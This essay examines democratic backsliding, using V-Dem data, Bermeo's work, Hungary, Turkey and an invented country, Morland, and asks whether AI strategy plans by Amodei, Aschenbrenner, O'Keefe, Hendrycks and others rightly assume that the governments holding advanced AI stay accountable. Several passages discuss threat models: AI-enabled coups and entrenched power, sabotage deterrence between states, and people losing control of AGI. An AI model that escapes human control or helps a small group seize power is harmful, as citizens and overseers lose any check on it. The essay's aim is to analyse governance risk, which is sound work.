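# Democratic Backsliding and the Question of Who Will Govern Advanced AI

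## Types of government and the states that hold advanced AI

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions, usually by elected leaders. The term became common in political science in the 2010s, after the spread of democracy that began with Portugal's 1974 revolution had stalled. Advanced AI means artificial intelligence ranging from today's strongest models to systems that would outperform human experts at most tasks.

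Many people who write plans for advanced AI want democracies to control it, or assume that any government overseeing an AI company will itself face oversight. They have in mind an accountable government, one that courts, a legislature, a free press and elections can check and remove. Some governments fit that description, but others never did or no longer do.

### Four types of government

Most states now hold multiparty elections, so holding one is weak evidence that voters can remove their rulers. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) sorts states into four types by how their elections and other institutions work in practice. It uses data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that has thousands of country specialists answer standard questions about each country's politics.

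A closed autocracy lacks real multiparty elections for its chief executive, its legislature or both. China, a one-party state, is an example. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections for both, but they are not free and fair because the government limits the opposition parties, the press or the vote itself. V-Dem classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy for 2025, after years of rule by Viktor Orbán.

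Hungary also shows that rulers sometimes lose elections they have tilted. Orbán lost one in 2026, and Péter Magyar became prime minister that May. Lührmann and colleagues did not accept a change of ruling party as proof of democracy, partly because such losses happen. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, describes a government working energetically to rebuild Hungarian democracy. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, considers undoing Orbán's damage harder than beating him was.

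In V-Dem's scheme, a state must pass three tests to count as an electoral democracy, the lowest class of democracy. Several parties must really compete, irregularities must not have decided the election result, and the freedoms that give a vote its meaning, such as freedom of speech and of association, must reach a minimum level overall. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), lists the United States as an electoral democracy for 2025, with a mark to show that it may belong one class higher, given the uncertainty in the data.

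A liberal democracy has everything an electoral democracy has, plus courts and a legislature that strongly limit the executive, transparent laws, and access to justice for both men and women. Taiwan is a liberal democracy.

Voters' power to remove their rulers separates democracy from autocracy, and the power of judges and legislators to restrain those rulers between elections separates liberal from electoral democracy. People who write about AI and "the democracies" seldom say which of these powers their arguments depend on. The difference could be large, because a government can decide in secret, within a week, what to do with an AI system, and the next election may be three years away.

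The four categories are crude. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* cites Zambia, which moved from electoral autocracy to electoral democracy in 2005 because its score rose slightly past a threshold, although its politics had barely changed. Switzerland is classified as a liberal democracy from 1849, though Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. A country can therefore change category with little political change, and its politics can improve or worsen considerably while its category stays the same.

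### How backsliding differs from a coup

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting head of government. In an executive coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo (2016) found in *On Democratic Backsliding* that both had become rarer in democracies since the Cold War, while a slower method, which she named executive aggrandizement, had become more common. In this method, an elected leader weakens the checks on his or her own power one at a time, through legal channels, and can present each change as the will of the voters.

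In Morland, an invented country, a prime minister wins a fair election with a large majority. In her first year parliament lowers the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. This forces out a third of the senior judges, and a committee her party controls picks their successors. The next year a new law requires broadcasters to be "balanced" and creates a media council to fine those that are not. Ministries move their advertising to friendly newspapers, and two critical ones close for lack of money. In the third year parliament cuts short the terms of the election commissioners and appoints new ones, who redraw the constituencies. The opposition challenges this in the constitutional court, where the new judges uphold it. At the next election officials count every vote honestly, but the opposition wins 48 percent of the votes and 35 percent of the seats.

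Nobody in Morland broke the law, and nobody can name the day on which the country stopped being a liberal democracy.

Bermeo's main real-world example is Turkey, where elected officials with a strong popular mandate gained more power over the courts. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 national elections and gained votes in 2007 and 2011. A 2010 referendum approved two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

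According to Bermeo, people don't resist sooner mostly because each step is ambiguous. Established democracies often change their election and media laws, and it is hard to prove that a particular change has a bad purpose. Judges and journalists who object look like interest groups defending their own jobs. In some countries the institutions under attack also had poor democratic records, as the old military and civilian elites in Turkey did, so reasonable people welcomed some of the changes.

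Bermeo nonetheless preferred this mixture to the old one. A leader who slowly dismantles checks leaves some in place, and the opposition can win power back as long as elections remain somewhat competitive. Hungary in 2026 fits that hope. Bermeo also offered Venezuela as an encouraging example after the opposition won its legislature in 2015, but V-Dem lists it as an electoral autocracy ten years later.

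Writers define democratic backsliding differently. Bermeo counts coups as one form of it. A narrower definition, now common, covers only gradual decline under elected leaders, usually through executive aggrandizement. V-Dem's researchers use the broader term autocratization for any substantial decline in democracy, including in states that were already autocracies.

Backsliding has no clear date, which may be its most awkward feature for anyone designing an agreement between states. Allies can cut off a junta the morning after a coup. Morland would change little from one day to the next, so its allies would have to choose a date themselves.

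### What advanced AI runs on, and where it is

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which its developer runs an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data and adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs are good. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes more calculations. Compute is the processing power for both, and it comes from specialized chips that companies install by the thousands in data centers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute exists and who has it, calls compute a critical ingredient at every stage.

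Compute matters to governments because it is physical. Someone can copy a model onto a disk and carry it over a border, but a data center stands in one country, under that country's laws, and its chips came from a small number of factories.

A state can have power over advanced AI because the leading developers are on its territory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models released in 2025 by developers in the United States, 30 by developers in China and 5 by developers in South Korea. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. The list is hand-picked and does not measure how capable each model is, so it probably understates the gap between the top two countries and the rest.

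Data centers also give a state some control over AI. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as Germany, Britain or China, which have roughly 450 to 530 each. But a data center may be small or full of older machines, so estimates of where the chips went are more useful. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of its findings, estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. A large Chinese site in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei chips, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data center, in Tennessee.

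Then there is the chip supply chain, where smaller states have their chance:

- American companies do most of the design. Nvidia alone accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute.
- South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, with Micron of the United States, are the leading makers of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the chips.
- TSMC, a company in Taiwan, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. It began to operate an expansion in the United States in 2025.
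- The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits on the chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and tools that go with them.

Taiwan and the Netherlands can make it very hard for another country to build AI models, though neither leads in building them. China's case shows how well this works in practice. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that American export controls block its most important ways of catching up. But smugglers get around the controls, and Epoch's middle estimate is that by the end of 2025 they had brought China chips equal to about a third of its total compute.

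The advanced AI discussed here belongs to private companies, not states. Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. When people say that the United States "holds" advanced AI, they mean that its government has jurisdiction over these companies and a few others.

### Four ways a state can govern AI

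The reach takes four main forms, and most governments combine them.

A state can own AI by running the laboratory itself or holding a controlling share, just as the US government owns the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons. Officials then give the orders, and there is no outside company that could refuse them. State ownership is uncommon among leading developers so far. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 87 came from industry alone.

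A state can regulate AI through general rules published in advance, with penalties that companies can contest in court. Examples include safety-testing requirements, licenses for powerful models and export controls on chips. States in the chip supply chain rely mainly on regulation, since their governments decide which exports to permit.

A government can buy AI and attach conditions to the purchase. A company that earns a large part of its income from one customer will hesitate to refuse that customer. Bermeo describes this kind of pressure on the Turkish press. Holding companies that depended on government contracts owned many of the media outlets, so journalists had to choose between speaking freely and keeping their jobs. More than eighty lost their jobs during the 2013 protests alone.

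A state can also coerce AI developers by threatening a particular company or its staff with harm unless they do as officials wish. The threat may be prosecution, a tax inquiry, loss of a license, or seizure under emergency powers. Even when the threat rests on a valid law, it is coercion if officials use that law to extract something it does not entitle them to.

Liberal democracies use the first three routinely and are sometimes guilty of the fourth. They differ from other governments in that somebody can stop them when they go too far, and backsliding weakens that check. Suppose Morland has an AI company, and a law that predates the prime minister lets a licensing authority withdraw a model's license on national security grounds. The interior ministry asks the company for a system to identify protest organizers from phone records. The company declines, and the authority announces a review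 of its license. In the prime minister's first year, the company would go to court and very likely win, and the newspapers would print the story. By her fourth year, her party has chosen the judges and the critical newspapers have closed, so the authority can use the unchanged licensing law to coerce the company.

Democratic backsliding also weakens oversight of the AI that a government buys or owns. A legislature that controls the budget can ask what the army is doing with the models it bought, or what a state laboratory is building, but it will not ask if the prime minister controls it.

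People who plan for advanced AI have to consider that states may change their type of government. Under the entente strategy, for example, a coalition of democracies would gain and keep a lead in advanced AI, so it matters a great deal that its members remain democracies. Yet Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, ceased to be a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years, though they still classify it as an electoral democracy. Others may dispute that judgment, but it raises the question of what should happen under plans that name democracies as the proper holders of AI if one of those states stops being a democracy.

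## What AI strategy documents assume about governments

Nearly every plan for advanced AI gives a government a role, as the AI's owner, its regulator or its biggest customer. These plans usually assume that the government will be accountable, but they rarely argue for that assumption. Most just refer to "democracies" or mention the American constitution before turning to other subjects, such as chips.

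AI strategy documents make assumptions of varying strength about governments. The weakest is that the state in question is a democracy today. A stronger one is that it will remain a democracy after it gains control of advanced AI. The strongest is that AI controlled by democracies will make other countries more democratic too. Someone can easily accept the first assumption and reject the other two.

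### Who would hold the AI

The best-known plan is the entente strategy. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that "a coalition of democracies" should gain a clear lead, even a temporary one, in "powerful AI". He uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once.

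The coalition would first secure its chip supply, expand its AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making machines away from its adversaries. It would then use AI to build military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that support the coalition. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would see that they were better off giving up the contest. Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

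In Amodei's plan, private companies build the AI and cooperate closely with democratic governments. He does not explain who decides if a company and a government disagree. He also gives no test for which states count as democracies, and no procedure for a member state that stops being one.

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts how governments will become involved in AI. *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans, will give its owner a decisive military advantage, so an alliance of democracies must build it well before anyone else. In *The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running the effort to build superintelligence. He expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the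 cloud companies and the government, rather than be nationalized outright. They would work for the Pentagon roughly as Boeing does.

Aschenbrenner mainly forecasts a government-run AI project, but he also thinks there is no better option. He argues that startups can't keep Chinese spies out and that no CEO should command such a weapon. He writes that the country will need the government to run the project "regardless of the Administration". His case therefore doesn't depend on who is president, so it relies on the institutions around the president.

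In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a program to acquire human-level AI, similar to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*).

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes leaving AI with private companies and having each state regulate its own companies. Member states would commit to holding the most capable models to common safety standards, sharing the benefits with poorer countries, and stopping non-members from undercutting the agreement. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they supply more than 90 percent of the value in the chip supply chain and can refuse to sell. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies may join. He warns that if China built its own chip industry, the scheme would be much weaker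 without China.

OpenAI presents its strategy as democratic. In July 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published an op-ed whose headline called for a democratic vision of AI to prevail over an authoritarian one. In May 2025 the company launched OpenAI for Countries to help foreign governments build data centers and adapt its models for their citizens. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. So OpenAI's use of "democratic" describes the supplier and doesn't require the customer to be a democracy.

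The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is blunter. Its stated aim is global dominance in AI, and it offers American chips and models to countries based on their willingness to join an American-led alliance. Its restrictions target foreign countries, mostly China. Neither OpenAI nor the White House says what should happen if the American government itself became less accountable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the exception, since its plan does not depend on any government being democratic. It refers to "states" and "AI superpowers". Each superpower has its own AI and deters the others from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt, through means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on nuclear deterrence. In *On the Rationality of Deterring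 ASI*, a summary posted with the paper, Hendrycks dismisses attempts to keep governments out of AI because governments already see it as a route to military dominance.

### What is supposed to restrain the holder

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest defense of trusting the American government. He calls it Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who preferred institutions that had lasted to newly designed ones. Aschenbrenner writes that courts, laws, norms and generals who refuse illegal orders "have withstood the test of hundreds of years", whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed at their first test. He adds that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that Americans do not deal with that danger by giving nuclear arsenals to private companies.

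This is a strong argument against letting a chief executive command a superintelligence, but it is incomplete as an argument that the government will stay accountable, as Aschenbrenner's own account shows. He describes a dictator who no longer needs to fear a coup or a popular uprising because his robotic soldiers and police are "programmed to be perfectly obedient". But his list of American checks includes generals who refuse illegal orders, and a robot army would obey an American president as readily as a Chinese one unless its makers had built in some reason to refuse. Katzke and Futerman argue that we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and that for the same reason a superintelligent system would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that outrank its operators' instructions.

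Aschenbrenner proposes some new checks on the AI project. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, so he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time. He also wants to include allies, on the model of the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. But he concedes that almost nobody has worked out how the checks would operate. Senate confirmation restrains a president only if senators are willing to vote no, and democratic backsliding often leaves the legislature under the executive's control.

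He gives an unusual reason for preferring democracy, writing that he believes in it "because I don't know what the right values are". He would rather trust a system that can experiment and correct its errors than any particular set of beliefs. His preference therefore depends on democracy keeping that ability. A country might still hold elections and be called a democracy after losing the courts, press and opposition that expose mistakes, but it would no longer have the quality he values.

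Amodei's 2024 strategy relies mainly on good judgment. He wrote that it will require "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to offer benefits and when to use force, but he did not discuss what would happen if a coalition member's leaders judged poorly or used good judgment only to serve their own interests.

O'Keefe proposes more enforcement mechanisms. An international body would set standards and send inspectors, members would review one another, and powerful states would use their intelligence services and diplomacy to detect violations. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to leading chips and models. This could work well against a middling power, but it is doubtful that it would work against the United States, which O'Keefe names as the enforcer and which has most of the world's AI compute. He does suggest procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses"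 of stronger members, and the allies' one real threat would be to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on foreign adversaries to check a government that holds advanced AI. This check would still work if that government's courts failed, because China would have the same reason to sabotage an American bid for dominance whether or not the American president obeyed judges. But the threat of sabotage can only stop a state from dominating other states. It would not deter a government from using AI on its own citizens at a level its rivals could tolerate.

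*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence with reservations, argues that sabotage would slow AI development without halting it for good, and that it risks military escalation. AI projects may also become very hard to hack or sabotage. That would leave only the threat of missile attacks as a deterrent, which would be dangerously unstable.

| Plan | Who holds the AI | What should check the holder | If the check fails |
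|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Private companies, in close cooperation with a coalition of democracies | The members' own institutions and wise leadership | No provision |
| Amodei, 2026 | The same, with limits on what democracies may do | Bans on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and oversight from outside the executive | New laws or a constitutional amendment, but nothing for a government that ignores them |
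| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A consortium led by the US government, with allies | Constitution, courts, Senate, officers who refuse illegal orders, allies | No provision |
| O'Keefe, 2024 | Private companies, each under its own state's rules | Inspections, peer review, control of chips | Expulsion and loss of chips, if the chip-making states agree |
| OpenAI for Countries, 2025 | OpenAI, with data centers in partner states | OpenAI's terms and American export rules | No provision for a change in the American government |
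| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | American companies, which also supply allies | Existing American law at home, export controls abroad | No provision |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Each AI superpower holds its own | Rivals' threat of sabotage | Sabotage, with a risk of escalation |

### The hope that AI will spread democracy

Only Amodei relies much on the boldest claim, and he came to it reluctantly. His 2024 essay is optimistic about medicine and poverty, but he sees no strong reason to expect AI to inherently favor democracy. He thinks it will probably improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats need. He also recalls that American policymakers expected free trade to liberalize China and many people expected the internet to weaken dictators, and that both hopes failed.

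He then argues that things could go better if democracies control the strongest AI. They could counter autocracies' propaganda and provide information services that autocracies can't technically block. He thinks people who are healthier, better educated and less afraid would be less drawn to authoritarian leaders. He also imagines an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia, advising dissidents everywhere. Under these conditions, he writes, AI "may actually structurally favor democracy everywhere".

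Each of these steps assumes that democracies hold the AI and remain democracies. If the leading state backslides, its AI could well weaken democracy instead of protecting it, because a government able to win an information war abroad could fight one at home. Amodei says that the coalition probably wouldn't need to spread propaganda of its own, only to counter attacks and keep information flowing. He is probably right about the need, but a government facing a close election might spread propaganda anyway.

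The claim that AI will spread democracy can't justify a plan that puts advanced AI mainly in the hands of a government whose own democracy is in trouble, because it gives no reason to expect that government's institutions to survive. The claim could still be true in places, since a dissident in an autocracy would benefit from a good uncensored AI even if the country that made it had weak courts.

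### Doubts that the planners already have

By January 2026 Amodei had become much more worried about democracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power, with the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second. AI companies such as his own and autocracies that merely host large data centers rank lower.

His reason is that abuse of power used to take a lot of people. Democracies normally have safeguards that keep the army and intelligence services from turning on the population, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around both. He worries that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also writes that some of the safeguards "are already gradually eroding in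 some democracies", though he names no country.

Amodei still wants to arm democracies with AI. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can turn on the body. He says they should use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. For autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice, which have legitimate defensive uses, he asks for extreme care and possibly oversight by branches of government outside the executive.

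One of his examples shows how existing law might fail. He thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation in public. In the past, nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe the recordings, combine them and estimate the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to close this gap in the law.

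Laws and amendments depend on the same legislature and courts that backsliding weakens. In Morland, the invented country whose prime minister captured its courts and media by legal steps, a ban on mass surveillance could remain law for years while judges she had chosen accepted each exception. A ban still helps, because it gives officials a reason to refuse and gives journalists and voters a clear line to point to, which they lack when a government moves by ambiguous steps. But it works best before a country has backslid far, so it is worth passing early.

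Amodei also hopes for an international taboo on the worst uses of powerful AI. He would treat some large-scale surveillance and propaganda with it as crimes against humanity. Companies could also publicly promise not to do certain things. His own company, Anthropic, is in an awkward position here. The Decoder reported that critics of the essay pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps American immigration authorities track migrants. Anthropic later had a dispute with the Pentagon over limits like these on how AI is used.

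Other planners have similar doubts but address them less fully. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a plan for a national program, warns that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". It proposes something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. The same passage says the project must also move fast because China has started.

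O'Keefe is more open about his assumptions. He writes that his scheme probably works best if private companies do most of the development and governments can be "largely trusted" to police them strictly and honestly, but that "these assumptions may not hold". He has in mind an ordinary government, rather than a backsliding one, that for national security reasons goes easy on its national champions, or builds its own AI and declines to regulate itself. Healthy democracies do this too, which suggests that the assumption of accountability was shaky even before any democratic decline.

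### Two attacks on the race

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety group at MIT, rejects the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024). He argues that if Western countries race, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He thinks companies will probably build AGI, AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, before anyone knows how to control it. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race because both sides lose if either one finishes. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the winner is a democracy, because no government would be in charge afterward.

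Tegmark wants countries to pursue "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, at full speed under binding safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. Developers of AGI would first have to prove its safety quantitatively, as makers of jet engines do. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then harmonize them and push other countries to follow.

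Tegmark's alternative requires each government to enforce the standards on its own companies and military, but it doesn't require any government to be democratic. A ruler who wanted AGI in order to control the population would have a strong reason to grant an exemption, and people would be less likely to find out where the courts and press were weak. Tegmark would presumably answer that even a ruler like that doesn't want to lose control to a machine, which is a good answer if the ruler agrees with him about the risk.

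Whether a reader finds Tegmark or Amodei more persuasive may depend on which catastrophe seems more likely to them. One commenter on Tegmark's essay suspected that Amodei considers permanent authoritarianism much more probable than loss of control, while people who worry most about AI safety believe the reverse. That is a guess about Amodei's views, but it fits both essays.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence rests on premises that make the race dangerous. The premises are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. If both are true, they argue, rivals might go to war to stop the leader, people might lose control of the AI, and the winner's own political system might not survive.

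This last danger bears directly on the entente strategy. Supporters of an American project appeal to the wisdom of the country's founders, who divided power among three branches of government. Katzke and Futerman accept that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, but they add the condition "Assuming the US maintains this character". A system that could overpower every foreign army could also overpower Congress and the courts. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. Racing adds to the danger because the work has to be fast and secret, so the public has no say in it.

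Aschenbrenner could reply with his point that the American military already has overwhelming force at home and has not used it. But a coup today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI can replace them, two centuries of restraint are weaker evidence about the future than he suggests, and Amodei's worry that too few people would be needed to use force becomes the central one.

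Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is achievable because the situation is a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it can be sure the other will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. If their illustrative numbers are read as their argument requires, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching the other, so they need a reliable way to verify each other's restraint.

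The model treats a state as a single actor that counts the disruption of its political system as a loss, but a leader who expected to control the AI might count the end of liberal democracy as a gain. Backsliding could therefore turn a government that would have cooperated into one that prefers to race. Verification would still help by showing the other side what was happening, but it couldn't make that leader want to stop.

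Some critics also doubt that democracy is the right thing to ask about. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs response to Amodei's 2026 essay, argues that autocracy concerns how a government treats its own people, while other countries should care whether it is aggressive. Amodei could reply that a regime free to repress at home is more dangerous abroad, and that a state that gains a decisive military advantage may become aggressive even if it wasn't before. Still, the critics have a point, because the plans treat "democratic" as shorthand for "safe for others" when these are separate claims.

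### "Still better than an autocracy"

Defenders of the entente strategy can accept most of this and still support it. They argue, roughly, that somebody is going to build powerful AI, and that if democracies hold back, the Chinese Communist Party may get there first. The Party already runs a high-tech surveillance state, and AI would remove its need for human enforcers, who sometimes refuse orders. In their view, it would be worrying for a democracy with damaged courts and a bullied press to hold this technology, but such a democracy could recover because it would still have elections, some independent judges and a population used to complaining. Amodei's 2026 position is close to this. He grants that democracies may abuse AI but sees no way to defeat autocracies other than arming democracies with it.

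The argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Aschenbrenner points out that no past dictatorship was permanent, and that superintelligence could remove nearly every historical threat to a dictator's rule. If so, it matters enormously whether the country that controls superintelligence can still change its government. Hungary shows that voters can remove a government even after it has spent years tilting the political system in its favor.

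But Hungary's government did not have superintelligence, and the argument holds only if a weakened democracy can still recover after it gets the AI. The intuition that a flawed democracy is better than a dictatorship comes from comparing them today, when both rely on the cooperation of officials, soldiers and taxpayers. If a flawed democracy's leaders no longer needed that cooperation, they might prevent recovery as thoroughly as any dictatorship, and the comparison would be between two entrenched governments.

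The argument also assumes that these two holders are the only options. Tegmark, and Katzke and Futerman, disagree because they think mutual restraint is possible. Aschenbrenner argues that any treaty of mutual restraint would be unstable, because a state that broke out of it could win everything within months. This may be the most important factual dispute among the planners. Amodei's own figures make the dispute less urgent than he suggests. He puts China several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, which leaves time to write the domestic limits he wants before the AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

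The race to build advanced AI must also not cause the damage it is supposed to prevent. A government that builds AI in secret, at speed and under threat of war will ask its legislature and courts not to interfere, and they may not regain some of the powers they give up. If racing makes a weakened democracy much weaker, it is misleading to compare that democracy as it is today with an autocracy. One can calculate the thresholds that determine whether the democracy's better chance of recovery still outweighs the added risks.

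A Kenyan or a Brazilian can't vote in American elections, so if the United States controls advanced AI, an accountable American government protects them only if American voters and judges care what it does abroad. For them, the argument for democratic control holds if a weakened democracy would treat foreigners better than an autocracy would, and holding elections isn't enough to show that it would.

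Finally, the institutions of a "weakened" democracy may be recovering or still getting worse, and a planner who looked only at their present condition could not tell which. On this argument, a recovering democracy, like Hungary in 2026, is a plausible holder of advanced AI, but one that is still getting worse might be an autocracy by the time the AI is ready.

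## Expert ratings of democracy since the mid-2000s

Telling whether a democracy is recovering or getting worse requires measuring it the same way every year. Election dates and the texts of laws are easy to look up, but it is much harder to establish whether judges dare to rule against a president or whether editors drop stories out of fear. The main democracy indices, including V-Dem, therefore rely on the judgment of country specialists, a method called expert coding. The resulting scores are informed opinion, and how far to trust them depends on how each organization collects and combines the specialists' answers.

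### From experts' answers to a score

V-Dem says it needs experts who know a country to judge, for example, whether its legislature investigates the executive in practice. Any researcher can check whether the legislature has the legal right to do so.

The V-Dem project aims for at least five experts on every question for every country and year, according to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026). Most are academics, and normally three of the five must be citizens or permanent residents of the country they rate. The project turns away people with close ties to political parties or senior officials. It keeps the experts' names secret, partly because some governments would punish them and partly because governments have reasons to pressure the people who rate them.

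Each expert picks an answer from a short scale, often 0 to 4, and states how confident he or she is. Averaging the answers would be crude because experts can use the scale differently. Suppose two experts on Morland agree about exactly what its government does to broadcasters. One of them, who grew up under a dictatorship, calls this treatment mild, while the other calls it severe.

V-Dem's statistical model treats each answer as an imperfect sign of an unobserved underlying level. It estimates how each expert uses the scale and how reliable each one is relative to the others, then weights their answers accordingly. Comparing countries requires some experts to rate the same things. About 600 have rated more than one country, and V-Dem also asks experts to rate short descriptions of hypothetical countries. If a Danish expert consistently grades the same descriptions more harshly than a Kenyan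 one, the model can allow for that when it compares Denmark with Kenya. The model can't correct an error that all the experts share, such as growing gloom about politics. Counts of events are a better test for that kind of error.

The model produces an estimate and an interval that has a 68 percent probability of containing the true value. Researchers more often use 95 percent. V-Dem calls a change between two years significant if their intervals don't overlap. If the errors in the two years were independent and equally large, this would happen roughly one time in six when nothing had changed. False alarms should be rarer in practice, since many of the same experts rate both years and tend to repeat their errors.

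V-Dem then combines the answers into five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials, the right to vote, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Together they make up the Electoral Democracy Index:

Electoral Democracy Index = ½ × (weighted average of the five) + ½ × (the five multiplied together)

In the weighted average, elected officials and the right to vote count for an eighth each and the other three components for a quarter each. Averaging lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Multiplying the five scores prevents this, which reflects the view that an honest vote count means little if the opposition can't campaign.

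Suppose Morland starts with 1 for both elected officials and the right to vote, 0.9 for both association and expression, and 0.8 for clean elections. The average is 0.90, the product is 0.65, and the index is 0.77. If freedom of expression then falls to 0.5, the average drops to 0.80, the product to 0.36, and the index to 0.58.

The Liberal Democracy Index adds the limits on the executive. V-Dem averages three more scores, for the courts' power over the executive, the legislature's power over it, and equality before the law together with individual liberty. Call that average L, and call the Electoral Democracy Index, raised to the power 1.585, P. Then:

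Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × P + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P × L

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with 0.5 on the electoral index and a perfect score for limits on its executive gets exactly 0.5 on the Liberal Democracy Index. With its original press freedom and a liberal component (L) of 0.9, Morland scores 0.69. If the prime minister captures the courts and parliament and L falls to 0.5, that score drops to 0.46. Morland's Electoral Democracy Index stays at 0.77 if the press, the parties and the elections don't change.

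This matters because V-Dem uses the Electoral Democracy Index to decide which countries are autocratizing. According to Nord and colleagues, V-Dem looks for yearly changes of more than 0.01 and declares an episode once they add up to more than 0.1 over several years. Morland's loss of press freedom would easily qualify, but the capture of its courts and parliament alone would not. In real countries these things usually happen together. But many plans for advanced AI rely on courts and legislatures to restrain a government between elections, and V-Dem's list of autocratizing countries is least sensitive to the capture of those institutions.

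The 0.1 threshold guards against mistaking noise for decline, but it also means that a country may backslide for years before V-Dem lists it. V-Dem then backdates the start of the episode. At the end of 2025, eight countries had fallen by at least 0.075 but had not yet reached 0.1. An alliance that suspended members only when V-Dem declared an episode would always act after the decline had begun.

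### Three other indices

Freedom House, an American nonprofit, scores political rights and civil liberties in 195 countries and 13 territories. It uses 25 indicators worth up to four points each, for a maximum of 100, and rates each place Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Its analysts and advisers settle the scores by consensus, whereas V-Dem's experts answer separately and V-Dem uses a model to reconcile their answers.

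International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization based in Stockholm, scores countries on representation, rights, rule of law and participation, with data back to 1975. It compiles its scores largely from other organizations' data, including V-Dem's, so agreement between International IDEA and V-Dem should not count as independent confirmation.

The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, publishes a Democracy Index that scores countries from 0 to 10 by combining experts' answers with opinion surveys.

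### The decline since 2005

V-Dem finds 12 countries autocratizing in 2005 and 44 in 2025. Over the same period the number of democratizing countries fell from 27 to 18. The number of autocratizing countries peaked at 50 in 2021, but Nord and colleagues warn against reading much into the small drop since then. Ten of the 44 are new to the list, while eleven episodes that V-Dem had counted as ongoing a year earlier have ended. Some ended because the government had succeeded, as in Russia and Türkiye, which are now stable autocracies.

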